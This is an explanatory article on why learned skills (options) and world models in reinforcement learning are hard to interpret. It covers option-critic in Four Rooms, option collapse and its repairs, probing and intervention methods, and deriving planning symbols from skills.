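# Why learned skills and learned world models in reinforcement learning are hard to read, and how people have tried to read them

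## Options, dynamics models and what counts as readable

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a program that plays a video game, learns to make a sequence of decisions. The agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. Over many attempts, it adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Modern agents usually store what they learn in neural networks.

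Besides a rule for choosing the next action, many agents learn abstractions such as options and dynamics models. An option, often called a skill, is a reusable piece of behaviour that lasts for several steps, such as walking to a door. A dynamics model predicts what an action will do before the agent takes it. An engineer who wrote either one by hand would name it and add comments, but a network that learns one stores it as weights and lists of numbers, with no record of what they mean. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2021) lists safety checks before deployment, responsibility after an accident and debugging among the practical reasons for wanting to know what they mean.

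### A grid with one door

Consider the example of a grid three cells high and seven cells wide. A wall fills the fourth column except for its middle cell, which is a door, with a room of nine cells on either side. The agent moves one cell north, south, east or west, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. Stepping onto the middle cell of the far right column earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other step earns 0.

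This is a small Markov decision process, the standard formal setting of reinforcement learning. It has states (the 19 cells), actions (the four moves), a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, a reward rule, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

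A policy gives, for each state, the probability of each action. The return is the discounted sum of rewards from some moment on:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The value of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect from that state if it follows the policy. With γ = 0.9 and a policy that always takes a shortest route, the door is three steps from the goal and has a value of 0.9² = 0.81. A corner at the far left is seven steps away and has a value of 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. Under a policy that always goes west, every cell has a value of 0. Actions also have values. At the door, going east is worth 0.81, while going west and then turning back is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. These two numbers rank the moves but give no other information about them.

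An option packages part of a policy. *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of the field by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), defines it as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩, following Sutton and colleagues (1999). I is the set of states where the option may start, π is a sub-policy that picks actions while the option runs, and β is the termination function, which gives the probability, for each state, that the option stops there and returns control. For "go to the door" in the grid, I is the nine cells of the left room, π moves the agent to the middle row and then east, and β is 1 at the door and 0 everywhere else.

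A policy over options chooses which option to run next. From the far corner it makes two choices, "go to the door" and then "go to the goal", while a policy over single moves makes seven. To plan with options, an agent can use an option model, which predicts where an option will end and how much reward it will collect on the way, with the discount for elapsed time already included. "Go to the door" takes four steps from the corner and collects no reward, so its model gives the door a weight of 0.9⁴, about 0.656. Multiplying this weight by the door's value of 0.81 gives 0.53, the same figure that seven single steps produced.

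Learned termination functions are seldom so clean. If an option o is running when the agent arrives in state s′, it continues with probability 1 − β and stops with probability β, so the value of arriving is

u(o, s′) = (1 − β(s′, o)) · q(s′, o) + β(s′, o) · v(s′)

where q(s′, o) is the value of carrying on with o and v(s′) is the value of letting the policy over options choose again. Nothing in this equation requires the stopping point to be a place that a person would have a word for. Many methods simplify the triple in ways that remove further clues. Option-critic, a method that learns options from reward alone, lets every option start in every state. Other methods fix β at a constant: an option that stops with probability 0.25 at each step lasts four steps on average and ends nowhere in particular. Some methods label each option with a code and train the agent so that different codes lead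 to distinguishable behaviour. As Klissarov and colleagues point out, such training ensures only that the codes can be told apart. Option 3 differs from option 5, and what either is for remains open.

A dynamics model of the grid is a table with 72 entries, one for each of the four moves in each of the 18 cells where the episode is still running. The entry for "cell beside the door, east" is the door. In larger environments, a network trained on recorded triples of state, action and next state replaces the table. To look several steps ahead, the agent feeds each prediction back into the model. The resulting sequence is called a rollout, and errors accumulate in it. If a model is right 99 times in 100 and its mistakes are independent and never corrected, it gets a 50-step rollout entirely right only about 60 percent of the time.

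Most recently studied agents receive images rather than coordinates. They use a world model, which combines the dynamics model with an encoder that compresses each image into a vector of numbers called the latent state. The world model often also includes parts that predict the reward or reconstruct the image. A latent model is faithful if its rollouts match the environment's true transitions. Some designs don't require this. For example, value-equivalent models only have to produce the right values.

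### One skill in two notations

Here is "go to the door" as a named operator, in a simplified form of PDDL, the standard language of classical planning:

```
go-to-door(room r, door d)
  preconditions:  in(agent, r),  connects(d, r)
  effects:        at(agent, d),  not in(agent, r)
```

The preconditions must be true before the agent can use the operator, and the effects are true afterwards. Terms such as "at" and "connects" are predicates, statements that are true or false of particular objects. Because r and d are variables, the same operator applies to any room and any door. A planner can chain such operators by matching effects to preconditions. For example, if "go through door d" requires at(agent, d), the planner puts "go to door d" first because its effect is at(agent, d).

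A program can learn operators like this one from experience if the experience is already recorded as predicates. *A Review of Symbolic, Subsymbolic and Hybrid Methods for Sequential Decision Making* (Núñez-Molina, Mesejo and Fernández-Olivares, 2023) describes the usual procedure. The program collects the states in which the action took place and infers the preconditions from the predicates present in them. It then infers the effects from the differences between the predicates before and after the action.

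The same skill inside a neural network might look like the table below. The figures are invented, but the form is typical. The network takes a latent state as input and outputs probabilities for the four moves and for stopping.

| Latent state | North | South | East | West | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.31, −1.20, 0.77) | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| (1.04, −0.18, 0.52) | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
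| (1.66, 0.07, −0.90) | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.97 |

Someone who knew that the last vector stands for the doorway could work out that this is an option for reaching the door, but no one could tell from the row alone. A real latent state also has hundreds of entries or more, and a real network produces a new row for every situation.

The operator is symbolic because it consists of discrete, named predicates that a person can read and a planner can manipulate. Rules and program code are also symbolic. The table is subsymbolic because its content lies in continuous weights and activations that have no assigned meaning. The two versions also hold different information, since the table contains only the route to the door and the operator leaves that route out.

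Symbolic form does not guarantee readability. Glanois and colleagues distinguish models that a person could simulate by hand from models that a person can break into parts, with every input and calculation making intuitive sense. A person could not simulate a decision tree thousands of branches deep by hand, but might manage a network with a handful of units. *Continual learning and refinement of causal models through dynamic predicate invention* (2026) presents a system that invents its own predicates for a grid task with lava and gives them labels such as p₂. The system reuses p₂ in its rules for movement and death. A reader can follow this useful structure from rule to rule, but someone still has to match p₂ to a human concept to learn what it means.

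A reader may want to know what an abstraction represents, why the agent chose it, or how the agent carries it out move by move, and an answer to one question may not answer the others. The first question might be about which situations an option leads to or which feature of the world a latent state tracks. For the second, the agent in the symbolic version chooses an option because the next operator in the plan needs its effect, whereas in the network version the only reason may be that 0.81 is larger than 0.66. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorts more than 250 papers in a related way, by whether they explain a whole policy, a stretch of behaviour or a single action.

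Claims that hierarchy makes agents readable are mostly about what an option represents. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a robot whose joint forces an onlooker can't interpret, but whose skills, such as "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor", are easy to follow. They add that not all hierarchical methods produce such behaviour. Glanois and colleagues found that when these methods are designed to be readable, the claim of readability usually covers only the upper level, and the networks that execute each skill stay opaque. That may be enough for someone supervising the robot, but not for an engineer who wants to know why it stumbles on the stairs.

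### Built to be read, or explained afterwards

Glanois and colleagues call a model interpretable when people can understand it directly. They use the term explainability when someone adds a step, usually after training, to explain a model that people cannot understand directly.

In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) write the first of these aims as an optimisation problem. The learner minimises its average error plus C times a penalty for being hard to interpret, subject to any hard constraints the designer sets. C sets how much error the designer would accept for a more readable result. The constraints depend on the domain. For options, a designer might require each termination function to be a single named predicate, so that an option could end "at the door" but not in an unnamed region of latent space.

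Hierarchy alone does little to ensure that a policy is readable. Saulières counts 54 works that learn an inherently understandable policy, 20 of which are hierarchical. Only 12 of those 20 focus on interpretability, and the others were mostly meant to improve performance or generalisation.

Explanation after the fact often relies on a surrogate, such as a decision tree trained to imitate the network. The tree is readable, but it may not be faithful, meaning that it may not match what the network computes. Rudin and colleagues regard this as the weak point of the whole approach. Their main example, from outside reinforcement learning, is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica built an approximation of COMPAS, found that race mattered in the approximation, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race beyond what age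 and criminal history would explain. Rudin and colleagues call that inference faulty, but note that the true dependence on race remains unclear because the formula is secret. A surrogate for an option carries the same risk, because it can agree with the network in every state the agent usually visits and still follow a different rule, which shows only when the agent reaches a new state.

### Probes and interventions

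Other methods look inside the network instead of imitating it. A probe is a small model trained after the network to predict a known quantity from its activations. To check whether a grid agent's latent state contains its column, a researcher runs the agent, records the latent vector z and the true column at each step, and fits weights w and a constant b so that w·z + b is close to the column number. If the formula also works on held-out steps, the vector encodes the column linearly.

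The probe has to be simple, because a powerful one could compute the answer itself, and its success would not show that the network represents the answer. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, add the condition that no equally simple function of the raw input can produce the same answer. If the grid agent receives its coordinates as input, a probe that finds the column in the latent state has only found information that was already in the input. On their definition, a network that engineers call a world model does not automatically contain one. The definition covers only the representation of states and leaves the effects of actions for later, so passing the test would not show that a dynamics model predicts well.

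Even a perfect probe shows only that information is present, not that the network uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a network that receives three numbers and computes three internal values: the sum of the first two, the sum of all three, and the third number. It outputs the second value. For the input 2, 3, 4, the internal values are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe can read the sum of the first two numbers perfectly from the first internal value. But changing that value from 5 to 100 leaves the output at 9, because the network doesn't use it to compute the output.

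Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that probing can show a correlation between a representation and a property, but leaves open whether the property is involved in the network's predictions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that researchers between 2016 and 2019 compiled a rich catalogue of information present in networks, but they warn that drawing conclusions from its presence still requires care.

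Replacing the 5 with 100 was an intervention, a deliberate change to a network's activations that tests whether behaviour changes as an interpretation predicts. In the grid, a researcher would edit the latent state so that the probe outputs column 2 instead of column 5, then check whether the agent moves as it does from column 2. If it does, that is much stronger evidence that the agent uses this representation than a probe alone could provide.

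*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) describes two problems with interventions. An edit meant to remove a property may leave traces that the network can still use, or it may damage other properties that go along with the target. Such damage can easily happen in the grid. In the middle row of the left room, the distance to the door is exactly 4 minus the column number, so an edit to one is likely to shift the other. If both edits change the behaviour in the same way, researchers cannot tell from this kind of experiment which property was responsible, a difficulty that *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) calls the Rashomon effect. The same paper notes that researchers have to choose the properties before starting, so they will miss any feature they didn't think to test for.

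Editing a network's activations may also change it so much that the result tells us little about the original network. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that, across a wide range of methods, altered activations often fall outside the range that the network produces on its own. This is sometimes harmless, but the response can also reflect an artificial state that would never occur in normal running. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes work by Makelov and colleagues showing that an edit can produce the predicted behaviour through a dormant pathway that the network does not normally use, though Wu and colleagues disputed how common this is in practice. The paper also cites Sutter and colleagues, who showed that a sufficiently expressive mapping can align any network with any algorithm. The demand for simplicity therefore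 applies to interventions as much as to probes, and a successful edit is most convincing when it is small and specific and the interpretation predicted its result in advance.

### What each notation costs

Núñez-Molina and colleagues compare symbolic and subsymbolic methods on five properties. They find symbolic methods better on efficiency, interpretability and generalisation to related tasks, and subsymbolic methods better on ease of use and the range of problems they can handle. A planner can use an explicit list of effects to guide its search, and an operator with variables can be reused in a grid with ten rooms. But somebody usually has to supply the predicates. Chance effects require a richer language than basic PDDL, and support for agents that see only part of their situation is limited. For some environments, such as a complex physics simulator, the reviewers consider a high-quality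 PDDL description infeasible. Their review covers only problems with finitely many states and actions, which suit symbolic methods, so the comparison may make those methods look better than they are.

Glanois and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about methods that start from a structured, logical description of the environment. These methods generalise well over objects and relations, but they need a hand-designed vocabulary and work poorly in noisy real-life settings. Suppose a robot judges its position from a poor camera. The predicate at(agent, d) must be true or false. If one blurred frame flips it to false, the next operator's precondition fails and the plan stops. A network trained on blurred frames can learn to handle the blur. Extracting the symbols automatically from raw images would remove the need for a hand-designed vocabulary, but Glanois and colleagues describe this as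 still a considerable challenge.

Rudin and colleagues find no scientific evidence for the common view that readable models must generally be less accurate. They argue that a readable model often ends up more accurate because people can see what is wrong with it and fix it. Their evidence concerns prediction from tables and images. On tables, where each column already means something, simple models do about as well as networks. They grant that networks have the advantage on raw inputs such as pixels, and there they recommend a network with interpretable parts. For an agent that learns from a screen, their argument supports building a more readable network much more than it supports replacing the network with rules.

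## Options learned from reward alone: option-critic in Four Rooms

Four Rooms is a 13-by-13 grid world that researchers have long used to study options. Walls divide it into four rooms connected by four doorways. Sutton and colleagues, who introduced options in 1999, gave their agent ready-made options for reaching the doorways. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) introduced a method that instead learns the sub-policies, the termination functions and the policy over options together from the task reward, without subgoals, demonstrations or extra rewards. The designer chooses only the number of options.

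### How return shapes an option

The "critic" in the name is the part that estimates values. At each step, the agent takes an action from the running option's sub-policy and observes the reward and the next state. The critic then corrects its estimate of how good that action was under that option. Next, the method makes actions with higher estimated values more likely and adjusts the termination function. The option then stops with probability β, and if it does, the policy over options picks the next one.

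Both adjustments follow the gradient of the return, the direction in which a small change to the parameters would increase the return fastest. The termination function β affects the return through u, the value of arriving in a state. This value is a weighted average of q, the value of carrying on with the current option, and v, the value of choosing again, and β sets the weights.

If β rises slightly, u changes by v − q times the amount of the rise. The difference in the other direction, q − v, is the advantage A of the running option: how much better it is to carry on than to choose again. Adding up this effect over everything the agent may encounter gives the termination gradient:

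∂(return)/∂ϑ = − Σ μ(s′, o) · ∂β(s′, o)/∂ϑ · A(s′, o)

Here ϑ stands for the parameters of the termination functions. The weight μ(s′, o) measures how often the agent arrives in s′ with o running, with later arrivals counting for less. The update makes the option less likely to stop in s′ if carrying on is better than choosing again, and more likely to stop if carrying on is worse.

Suppose the agent is at the door in the one-door grid, running an option whose sub-policy goes west before turning back. Continuing with this option is worth about 0.66, while choosing an option again could bring 0.81. The advantage of continuing is −0.15, so the termination probability at the door rises. The calculation does not use the fact that the cell is a door, so any other cell with the same advantage and number of visits would receive the same push toward termination.

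The objective contains only the return, so an option with a clear meaning gets no extra credit for it. Swapping the numbers of options 3 and 5 throughout would leave the return unchanged. Replacing "go to the door" with a series of one-step options that make the same moves would also leave it unchanged, because the trip from the far corner would still take seven steps and give a return of 0.53. Bacon and colleagues contrast their approach with methods that reward each option for reaching its own subgoal, which at least give each skill a stated purpose at the start. They also say that a designer can add any other preference to option-critic as an additional reward.

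### Doorways and a submarine

In the Four Rooms experiment, the agent started in a random cell and received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal in the east doorway. One move in three failed and sent the agent to a random neighbouring cell. After 1,000 episodes, the experimenters moved the goal to a random place in the lower right room. Averaged over 350 runs, option-critic learned the first task about as fast as two agents that chose single moves, and it recovered faster after the goal moved.

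Bacon and colleagues then mapped the grid for each of four options, with lighter shading where the option was more likely to stop. They report that, with both four and eight options, the options were more likely to stop near the doorways, "agreeing with the intuition that they would be good subgoals". Since nobody had told the agent about doorways, option-critic seemed to have rediscovered the options that Sutton and colleagues had supplied.

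The maps are weaker evidence than they look. They come without a count of how often each option stopped at a doorway, or a comparison between doorways and other cells the agent visits as often. One of the four doorways was also the goal during the first 1,000 episodes, so it mattered for reasons other than connecting two rooms. A termination map also shows where an option may stop, but not whether its sub-policy was heading there.

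The same paper gives a simpler example from Seaquest, an Atari submarine game. Bacon and colleagues trained an agent with only two options and found the result easy to interpret. One option specialised in sequences that included the up button, and the other in sequences that included the down button. In a typical stretch of play, the submarine rose under option 0 and then dived under option 1. They note that a different method, which partitions a graph of the game's states, had found options with a similar structure.

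"Up" and "down" describe what the options do with the controls, but not why the agent switches between them, which might be to reach a diver, avoid a shark or get air. The description also depended on having only two options. The main Atari experiments used eight, and Bacon and colleagues give no similar summary of those.

### Options that collapse

Bacon and colleagues had already noticed in the Atari experiments that the termination gradient tended to shorten options as training went on. They expected this problem, since single moves are enough to solve any Markov decision process. Klissarov and colleagues add that an agent restricted to a fixed set of options may be unable to behave optimally. For example, its door-opening skill may lack the push-and-jiggle motion needed for a door that sticks. Maximizing return alone therefore does little to keep options long.

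*The Termination Critic* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) attributes part of the shrinkage to noise. An option stops when another appears to be worth more, and the value estimates fluctuate enough during learning for this to happen often, even when the options are equally good. Eventually each option lasts for a single action. The policy over options then chooses at every step, as an ordinary policy would, but it picks an option number instead of a move.

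Options can also collapse in the opposite way, with one option taking over the whole task. *Attention Option-Critic* (Chunduru and Precup, 2022) reports a case from Four Rooms in which option-critic used one of its four options 88.12 percent of the time, another 11.88 percent, and the remaining two never. Averaging over ten runs hid this imbalance, because the dominant option varied from run to run. Each option's mean share was close to a quarter, but the standard deviations were between 0.27 and 0.33.

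Either outcome gives a reader little to label, because a one-step option is just a single move and an option that does everything is as opaque as the original policy. Chunduru and Precup also found that option-critic's options kept changing after performance had levelled off, so a label that fitted an option at one point in training might not fit it 100,000 frames later.

### Repairs that add to the objective

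Bacon and colleagues made the earliest fix in their Atari experiments, where they added a margin of 0.01 to the advantage so that an option could be slightly worse than the alternative without becoming more likely to stop. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) justified the margin in *When Waiting is not an Option*. They argue that choosing an option takes computation while following one takes little, so an agent with limited resources should incur a deliberation cost η each time it switches. In the termination gradient, the advantage A becomes A + η. If the running option is 0.02 worse than choosing again and η is 0.05, A + η is 0.03, and the update makes the option less likely to stop.

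A longer option spreads the cost over more steps. If an option continues with probability κ at each step, Harb and colleagues calculate the average cost per step as (1 − γκ)η. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.9, this is about 0.11η, compared with the full η for an option that always stops after one step. They also claim that longer options are easier to interpret, because an option's number then stands for more behaviour. An observer does have fewer labels to follow, but the cost does nothing to make the behaviour under each label coherent.

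The size of η is hard to choose because, as Harutyunyan and colleagues found, the method is highly sensitive to it. In their Four Rooms comparison, options trained with a deliberation cost tended to have a termination probability of either zero everywhere, so they never stopped, or one everywhere, so they stopped after every step. Harutyunyan and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, though their plots cover a range of deliberation costs.

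In *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026) still treat collapse as an open problem and replace the fixed cost with one that depends on the situation. Their target for the cost is the amount by which the running option beats its best alternative, or zero if it doesn't. An agent trained only to maximise return minus the cost would learn to set the cost to zero, so they train the cost separately to match the target. They tested the method in Pinball, where the agent steers a ball around obstacles. In the first ten episodes after the goal moved, their agent succeeded 52 percent of the time, against 18 percent for an agent with a fixed cost. The comparison used ten training runs per method. It measures how well the agent adapts, so it doesn't establish that the options became easier to understand.

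Harutyunyan and colleagues went further and separated termination from the task reward. Their termination critic trains each option to end in a predictable place by minimising the entropy, or uncertainty, of its final state. An option that always ends in the same cell has an entropy of zero bits, while one that ends in each of four cells equally often has two bits. The sub-policies still learn from reward. To adjust the termination function β, the method learns an option model and uses it to calculate how changing β would alter the predicted final state.

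In a version of Four Rooms where the goal moved among eight locations, the resulting maps showed a high termination probability in small regions and a low one elsewhere, so a person can see where an option ends. However, any single state would satisfy the objective equally well, and in practice the method favours states that the agent visits often. When Harutyunyan and colleagues used the learned options for planning, they did about as well as the better sets of options aimed at randomly chosen goals. Predictable endings were useful, but they did not have to be in places that a person would have picked.

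Chunduru and Precup addressed both forms of collapse by giving each option its own mask, with values between 0 and 1, which multiplies the observation before it reaches the option. Each option therefore responds mainly to certain features. Training rewards both high return and masks that differ from one another, and in Four Rooms it also discourages a mask from changing abruptly between neighbouring states on a route. In their example, the four options had shares of 19.5, 34.3, 8.1 and 38.1 percent, and each worked mostly in its own part of the grid. The masks are an imperfect guide to where each option applies, because an option still ran with probability 0.17 in states where its mask was below 0.01.

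A person might divide the task by confining one option to each room. With this division, the agent learned more slowly than with the learned masks. Using two options per room helped, but learning was still significantly slower than with either attention option-critic or ordinary option-critic. With eight options and learned masks, the method sometimes spread the options too thinly, and some runs did not converge in the time allowed.

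Chunduru and Precup's Seaquest agent had two options, like the agent whose options Bacon and colleagues described as going up and down. In Chunduru and Precup's agent, one option was active about 70 percent of the time and appeared to attend to the fish and divers near the middle of the screen. The other seemed to attend to the oxygen bar and to objects arriving at the edges. Both descriptions can be right, since the training differed, but they show that the game alone doesn't determine what a pair of options will come to mean.

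### What the extra options were doing

These repairs left open whether learned termination had caused option-critic's good results. An agent in Four Rooms reaches the goal faster when it has more options, and readers had taken this as evidence that behaviour lasting several steps is valuable. Liu and Jing (2026) point out in their preprint, *When Do Options Help?*, that adding options allows more variety in long-lasting behaviour, but also gives the agent more separate sub-policies to train and moves more of the decision to the policy over options. They separate these three effects.

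Liu and Jing first argue that, in the implementation they study, training can raise the termination probability in a state but never lower it. This is because the advantage, which is the value of the running option minus the value of the best option available, is never positive. Training ends with a rule that continues the running option only if it is worth more than choosing again. If the termination function and the policy over options use the same value estimates, no option can be worth more than the best one, so the rule stops the option at every step. Liu and Jing call the rule vacuous in this case, because the agent behaves exactly as if it had no termination function.

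The termination rule can be harmful when the policy over options explores, meaning that the policy sometimes selects an option that doesn't look best in order to learn more about it. Liu and Jing construct a case with one state and two options. The good option gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise 0, and the bad option always gives 1/2. With probability 1/16, the first two trials of the good option both give 0, so its estimated value is 0. When the policy over options later selects the good option again, the termination rule compares the estimates, 1/2 and 0, and continues the bad option, so the agent never gets the evidence that would correct its estimate.

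On average, this agent loses at least (T − 2)/64 over T steps compared with always choosing the good option. An agent that stops at every step loses at most about 64 ln T + 2. Over 100,000 steps, the agent with the termination rule loses at least 1,562, while the agent that stops at every step loses at most 739. The proof uses a simplified agent that adds a bonus to the value of rarely tried options, whereas option-critic picks options at random a tenth of the time.

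The result describes a worst case. In an example from the appendix, the agent is already running the better option and the other one is worthless, so not exploring avoids wasted trials. An older theorem by Sutton and colleagues shows that stopping an option early improves performance if the agent does so whenever choosing again has a higher value than continuing. That theorem assumes exact values for a fixed policy over options, while a learning agent has only estimates that keep changing.

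Liu and Jing forced options to stop after every move. They used a version of Four Rooms in which every move carries a penalty of 1, so the shortest route is the best one, and averaged their results over five versions with different kinds of random movement. They froze each trained agent, switched off random exploration in its sub-policies and calculated the exact average number of steps it would need to reach the goal, up to a limit of 1,000.

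| Options | Steps with learned termination | Steps with forced termination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962.5 | 963.2 |
| 2 | 821.4 | 822.3 |
| 4 | 377.2 | 384.4 |
| 8 | 117.4 | 122.5 |

Increasing the number of options from one to eight cut the journey to about an eighth of its length, whether or not options could last. The differences between the columns were small enough to be due to chance at every number of options.

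With the original reward of 1 at the goal, the results were more mixed. Liu and Jing measured steps during the last 100 episodes of training, as in the original scaling result. With two options, learned termination shortened the journey by 12 to 24 percent across the five versions. It made little difference with four options and lengthened the journey by 11 to 37 percent with eight. This fits their argument that blocking exploration does more harm when there are more options to explore. However, their summary that learned termination contributes nothing is too strong for agents with two options. The figures do support the narrower conclusion that termination does not explain why adding options helps.

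### Policy necrosis and the factor of 250

Liu and Jing found that eight options did so much better than one because of how the sub-policies work, not because of long-lasting behaviour. Option-critic keeps a preference w for each action in each state and turns the preferences into probabilities proportional to exp(w/τ). The lower the temperature τ, the more small differences in preference affect the choice. The original experiment used τ = 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.25, so a single update multiplies the estimated advantage of an action by 0.25/0.001 = 250 before it affects the probabilities.

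Suppose all four moves start with a probability of 0.25 and one appears better than average by 0.008. Multiplying this advantage by 250 gives 2, so one update raises that move's probability to e²/(e² + 3), or about 0.71. An apparent advantage of 0.032 gives 8 and raises the probability to about 0.999. Early in training, the critic's estimates contain almost no information, so the move that gains probability is close to arbitrary.

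The choice then becomes almost impossible to undo, because the update for an action shrinks as its probability approaches 1 and the agent hardly ever tries the alternatives. Liu and Jing call this policy necrosis. An option is necrotic in a state if its sub-policy has committed there to an action that no optimal policy would take. In a typical option, about half of the states were necrotic when the reward was at the goal, and about three fifths were when every move was penalized.

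To test this explanation, they trained agents for 500 episodes, then copied them and continued training both copies. One copy trained as before, while the other took a random move a tenth of the time so that it could discover better actions. They then tested both without random moves from the sub-policies. The table gives the average number of steps at the end of training, with the reward at the goal.

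| Options | Steps without added exploration | Steps with added exploration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 306.7 | 55.4 |
| 2 | 152.9 | 67.2 |
| 4 | 79.1 | 69.3 |
| 8 | 56.4 | 60.4 |

A single option with added exploration did as well as eight options without it, and all 350 single-option runs improved. With eight options, the added exploration made performance slightly worse.

Adding options did not make the individual options any better. In one version of the environment, where each move carried a penalty of 1 and half of all moves sent the agent to a random cell, a typical option was necrotic in about 59 percent of states regardless of how many options there were. But the share of states in which every option was necrotic fell from 59 percent with one option to 36.5 percent with two, 15.5 percent with four and 3.9 percent with eight. If the options had failed independently of one another, the figure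 for eight would have been about 1.5 percent. The extra options served as backups, because where one had locked onto a bad move, another often had not.

A usable option helps only if the agent chooses it. With eight options, the policy over options favoured a necrotic option in 42.7 percent of states even though a usable one was available.

### What remains of the doorway maps

Liu and Jing did not examine where the learned termination probabilities were high, so their results don't show that the doorway maps were wrong. An option could be more likely to stop near doorways even if stopping there did not shorten the journey. As with the probe on the small adding network, a quantity can be readable without affecting the result. The maps describe the termination function, while forcing termination at every step intervenes on it, and the agent did about as well as before with this change under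 the cost-per-move reward.

The re-analysis suggests a less flattering explanation for the maps, which nobody has tested in these experiments. The light patches may partly reflect how often the agent visits those cells. If training can only raise a termination probability, and only when the agent arrives in a state with an inferior option running, then states the agent visits often will receive more of these increases. Doorways get many visits because every trip between rooms passes through one. Comparing them with other cells that the agent crosses equally often would help to test this explanation.

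A necrotic option can still be meaningful. Liu and Jing judge each action by whether it lies on a best route to the single goal. An option that always walked to the west doorway would count as necrotic wherever the goal lay in another direction, even though a person could easily describe what it does. Their account of arbitrary early commitments makes such orderly behaviour less likely but doesn't rule it out. A researcher could test whether an option has a destination by starting it in many different cells and recording where it ends. Harutyunyan and colleagues' option models contain this kind of information.

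The re-analysis rests on limited evidence. Diagnosing necrosis requires knowing the best actions in every state, which is possible in a grid of 104 free cells but not in an Atari game. Liu and Jing also trained neural networks on two continuous versions of Four Rooms, where added exploration again rescued a single option. With eight options, learned termination shortened the journey by 29 percent in one version and lengthened it by 16 percent in the other, but both estimates were too uncertain to show whether it helped or hurt. The goal stayed in one place throughout, so the study did not repeat the test in which option-critic recovered faster after the goal moved. Its argument also does not cover deliberation costs or the termination critic, because both change the objective. Liu and Jing leave open whether either can be shown to help.

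## Deriving symbols from skills an agent already has

In *From Skills to Symbols* (2018), Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez show how to derive a complete set of symbols for planning from records of where an agent's options start and end. They take the options as given, whether programmed or learned, and work out which facts a planner needs to chain them together, without anyone supplying predicates in advance. The symbols have no names, however, so a person must find out what each one means before reading a plan.

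Their opening example is a robot that has to fetch a key and open a lock. Its raw data are sensor readings and joint angles, but if it already has skills for approaching the key, approaching the lock, picking up the key and using it, it can plan with just four yes-or-no facts: whether it is near the key, whether it is next to the lock, whether it holds the key and whether the lock is open. An agent in a small grid with the same skills would need the same four facts.

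### Why start and end states are enough

Konidaris and colleagues define a symbol as a name for a set of states, together with a test for whether the current state belongs to that set. In the one-door grid, one symbol might name the nine cells of the left room and another the door.

Suppose the agent is somewhere in a set of states Z, and the plan is to run option o₁ and then option o₂. The plan is certain to work if it passes two checks:

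Z ⊆ I₁ and Z₁ ⊆ I₂

Here I₁ and I₂ are the sets of states where the two options can start, and Z₁ contains every state where o₁ could end after starting in Z. The sign ⊆ means every member of the first set is also in the second. A longer plan needs one check per option, and the goal counts as a final option that can start only in goal states.

In the grid, let Z be the left room, o₁ be "go to the door", and o₂ be "go to the goal", which can start at the door or in the right room. The first check passes because o₁ can start in all nine cells of Z. O₁ always ends at the door, so Z₁ contains only that cell, and the second check passes because o₂ can start there. The planner needs no information about the route for either check.

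Every check passes exactly when no possible run leaves the agent stuck partway, so the start sets and a rule for computing the end sets are sufficient to judge any plan. They are also necessary, because any other correct test would have to make the same distinctions.

The hard part is computing Z₁. If the end state depended arbitrarily on the exact start state, no compact rule could describe it. Konidaris and colleagues therefore assume that each option has a subgoal, meaning that it ends in the same set of states wherever it starts, or at least that the differences never affect which options can run next. "Go to the door" meets this condition. "Walk through the door you are facing" could lead to any of several rooms, so it meets the condition only if it is split into one option per door.

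A robot in a room full of objects needs a looser assumption, since no single skill puts every object in a particular place. The looser assumption is that each option drives some variables to a subgoal and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, closing a cupboard moves its door but not a bottle across the room. To compute Z₁, the method discards what Z specified about the variables the option changes and substitutes the option's end set.

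This method would get little useful information from option-critic's options. They can all start in any state, so any sequence of them passes every check except the last, which is whether the plan reaches the goal. An option that might stop almost anywhere does little to ensure that the plan passes that check. Konidaris and colleagues recommend "funnel-shaped" skills, which start in many states and reliably end in a few. The termination critic trains options to end in predictable places, so its options should be closer to this shape.

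Oddi, Rasconi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning High-Level Planning Symbols from Intrinsically Motivated Experience*, tried the procedure on options that a humanoid robot had learned by itself. They produced a working planning description but found problems in the abstraction step, which they reduced by changing the type of classifier that links each symbol to the robot's data.

### When the learned sets are slightly wrong

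Konidaris and colleagues first tested their method in the Playroom, a simulated room with a monkey and five objects (a light switch, a bell, a ball and two buttons). The agent has an eye, a hand and a marker. It can move each of them to any of the five objects and interact with each object, which makes 20 options. The monkey cries out if the agent throws the ball at the bell while the light is off and music is playing. The agent observes the environment as 33 continuous numbers.

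The researchers wrote the start and end sets by hand, and a short program converted them into 20 symbols in about half a second. A standard planner then took 2.77 milliseconds to find a 13-step plan for making the monkey cry out. A simple search over the sets themselves took 3.15 seconds. Some of this speedup came from the planner's better search strategy, which examined 30 possibilities instead of 667. The plan works for any arrangement of the objects.

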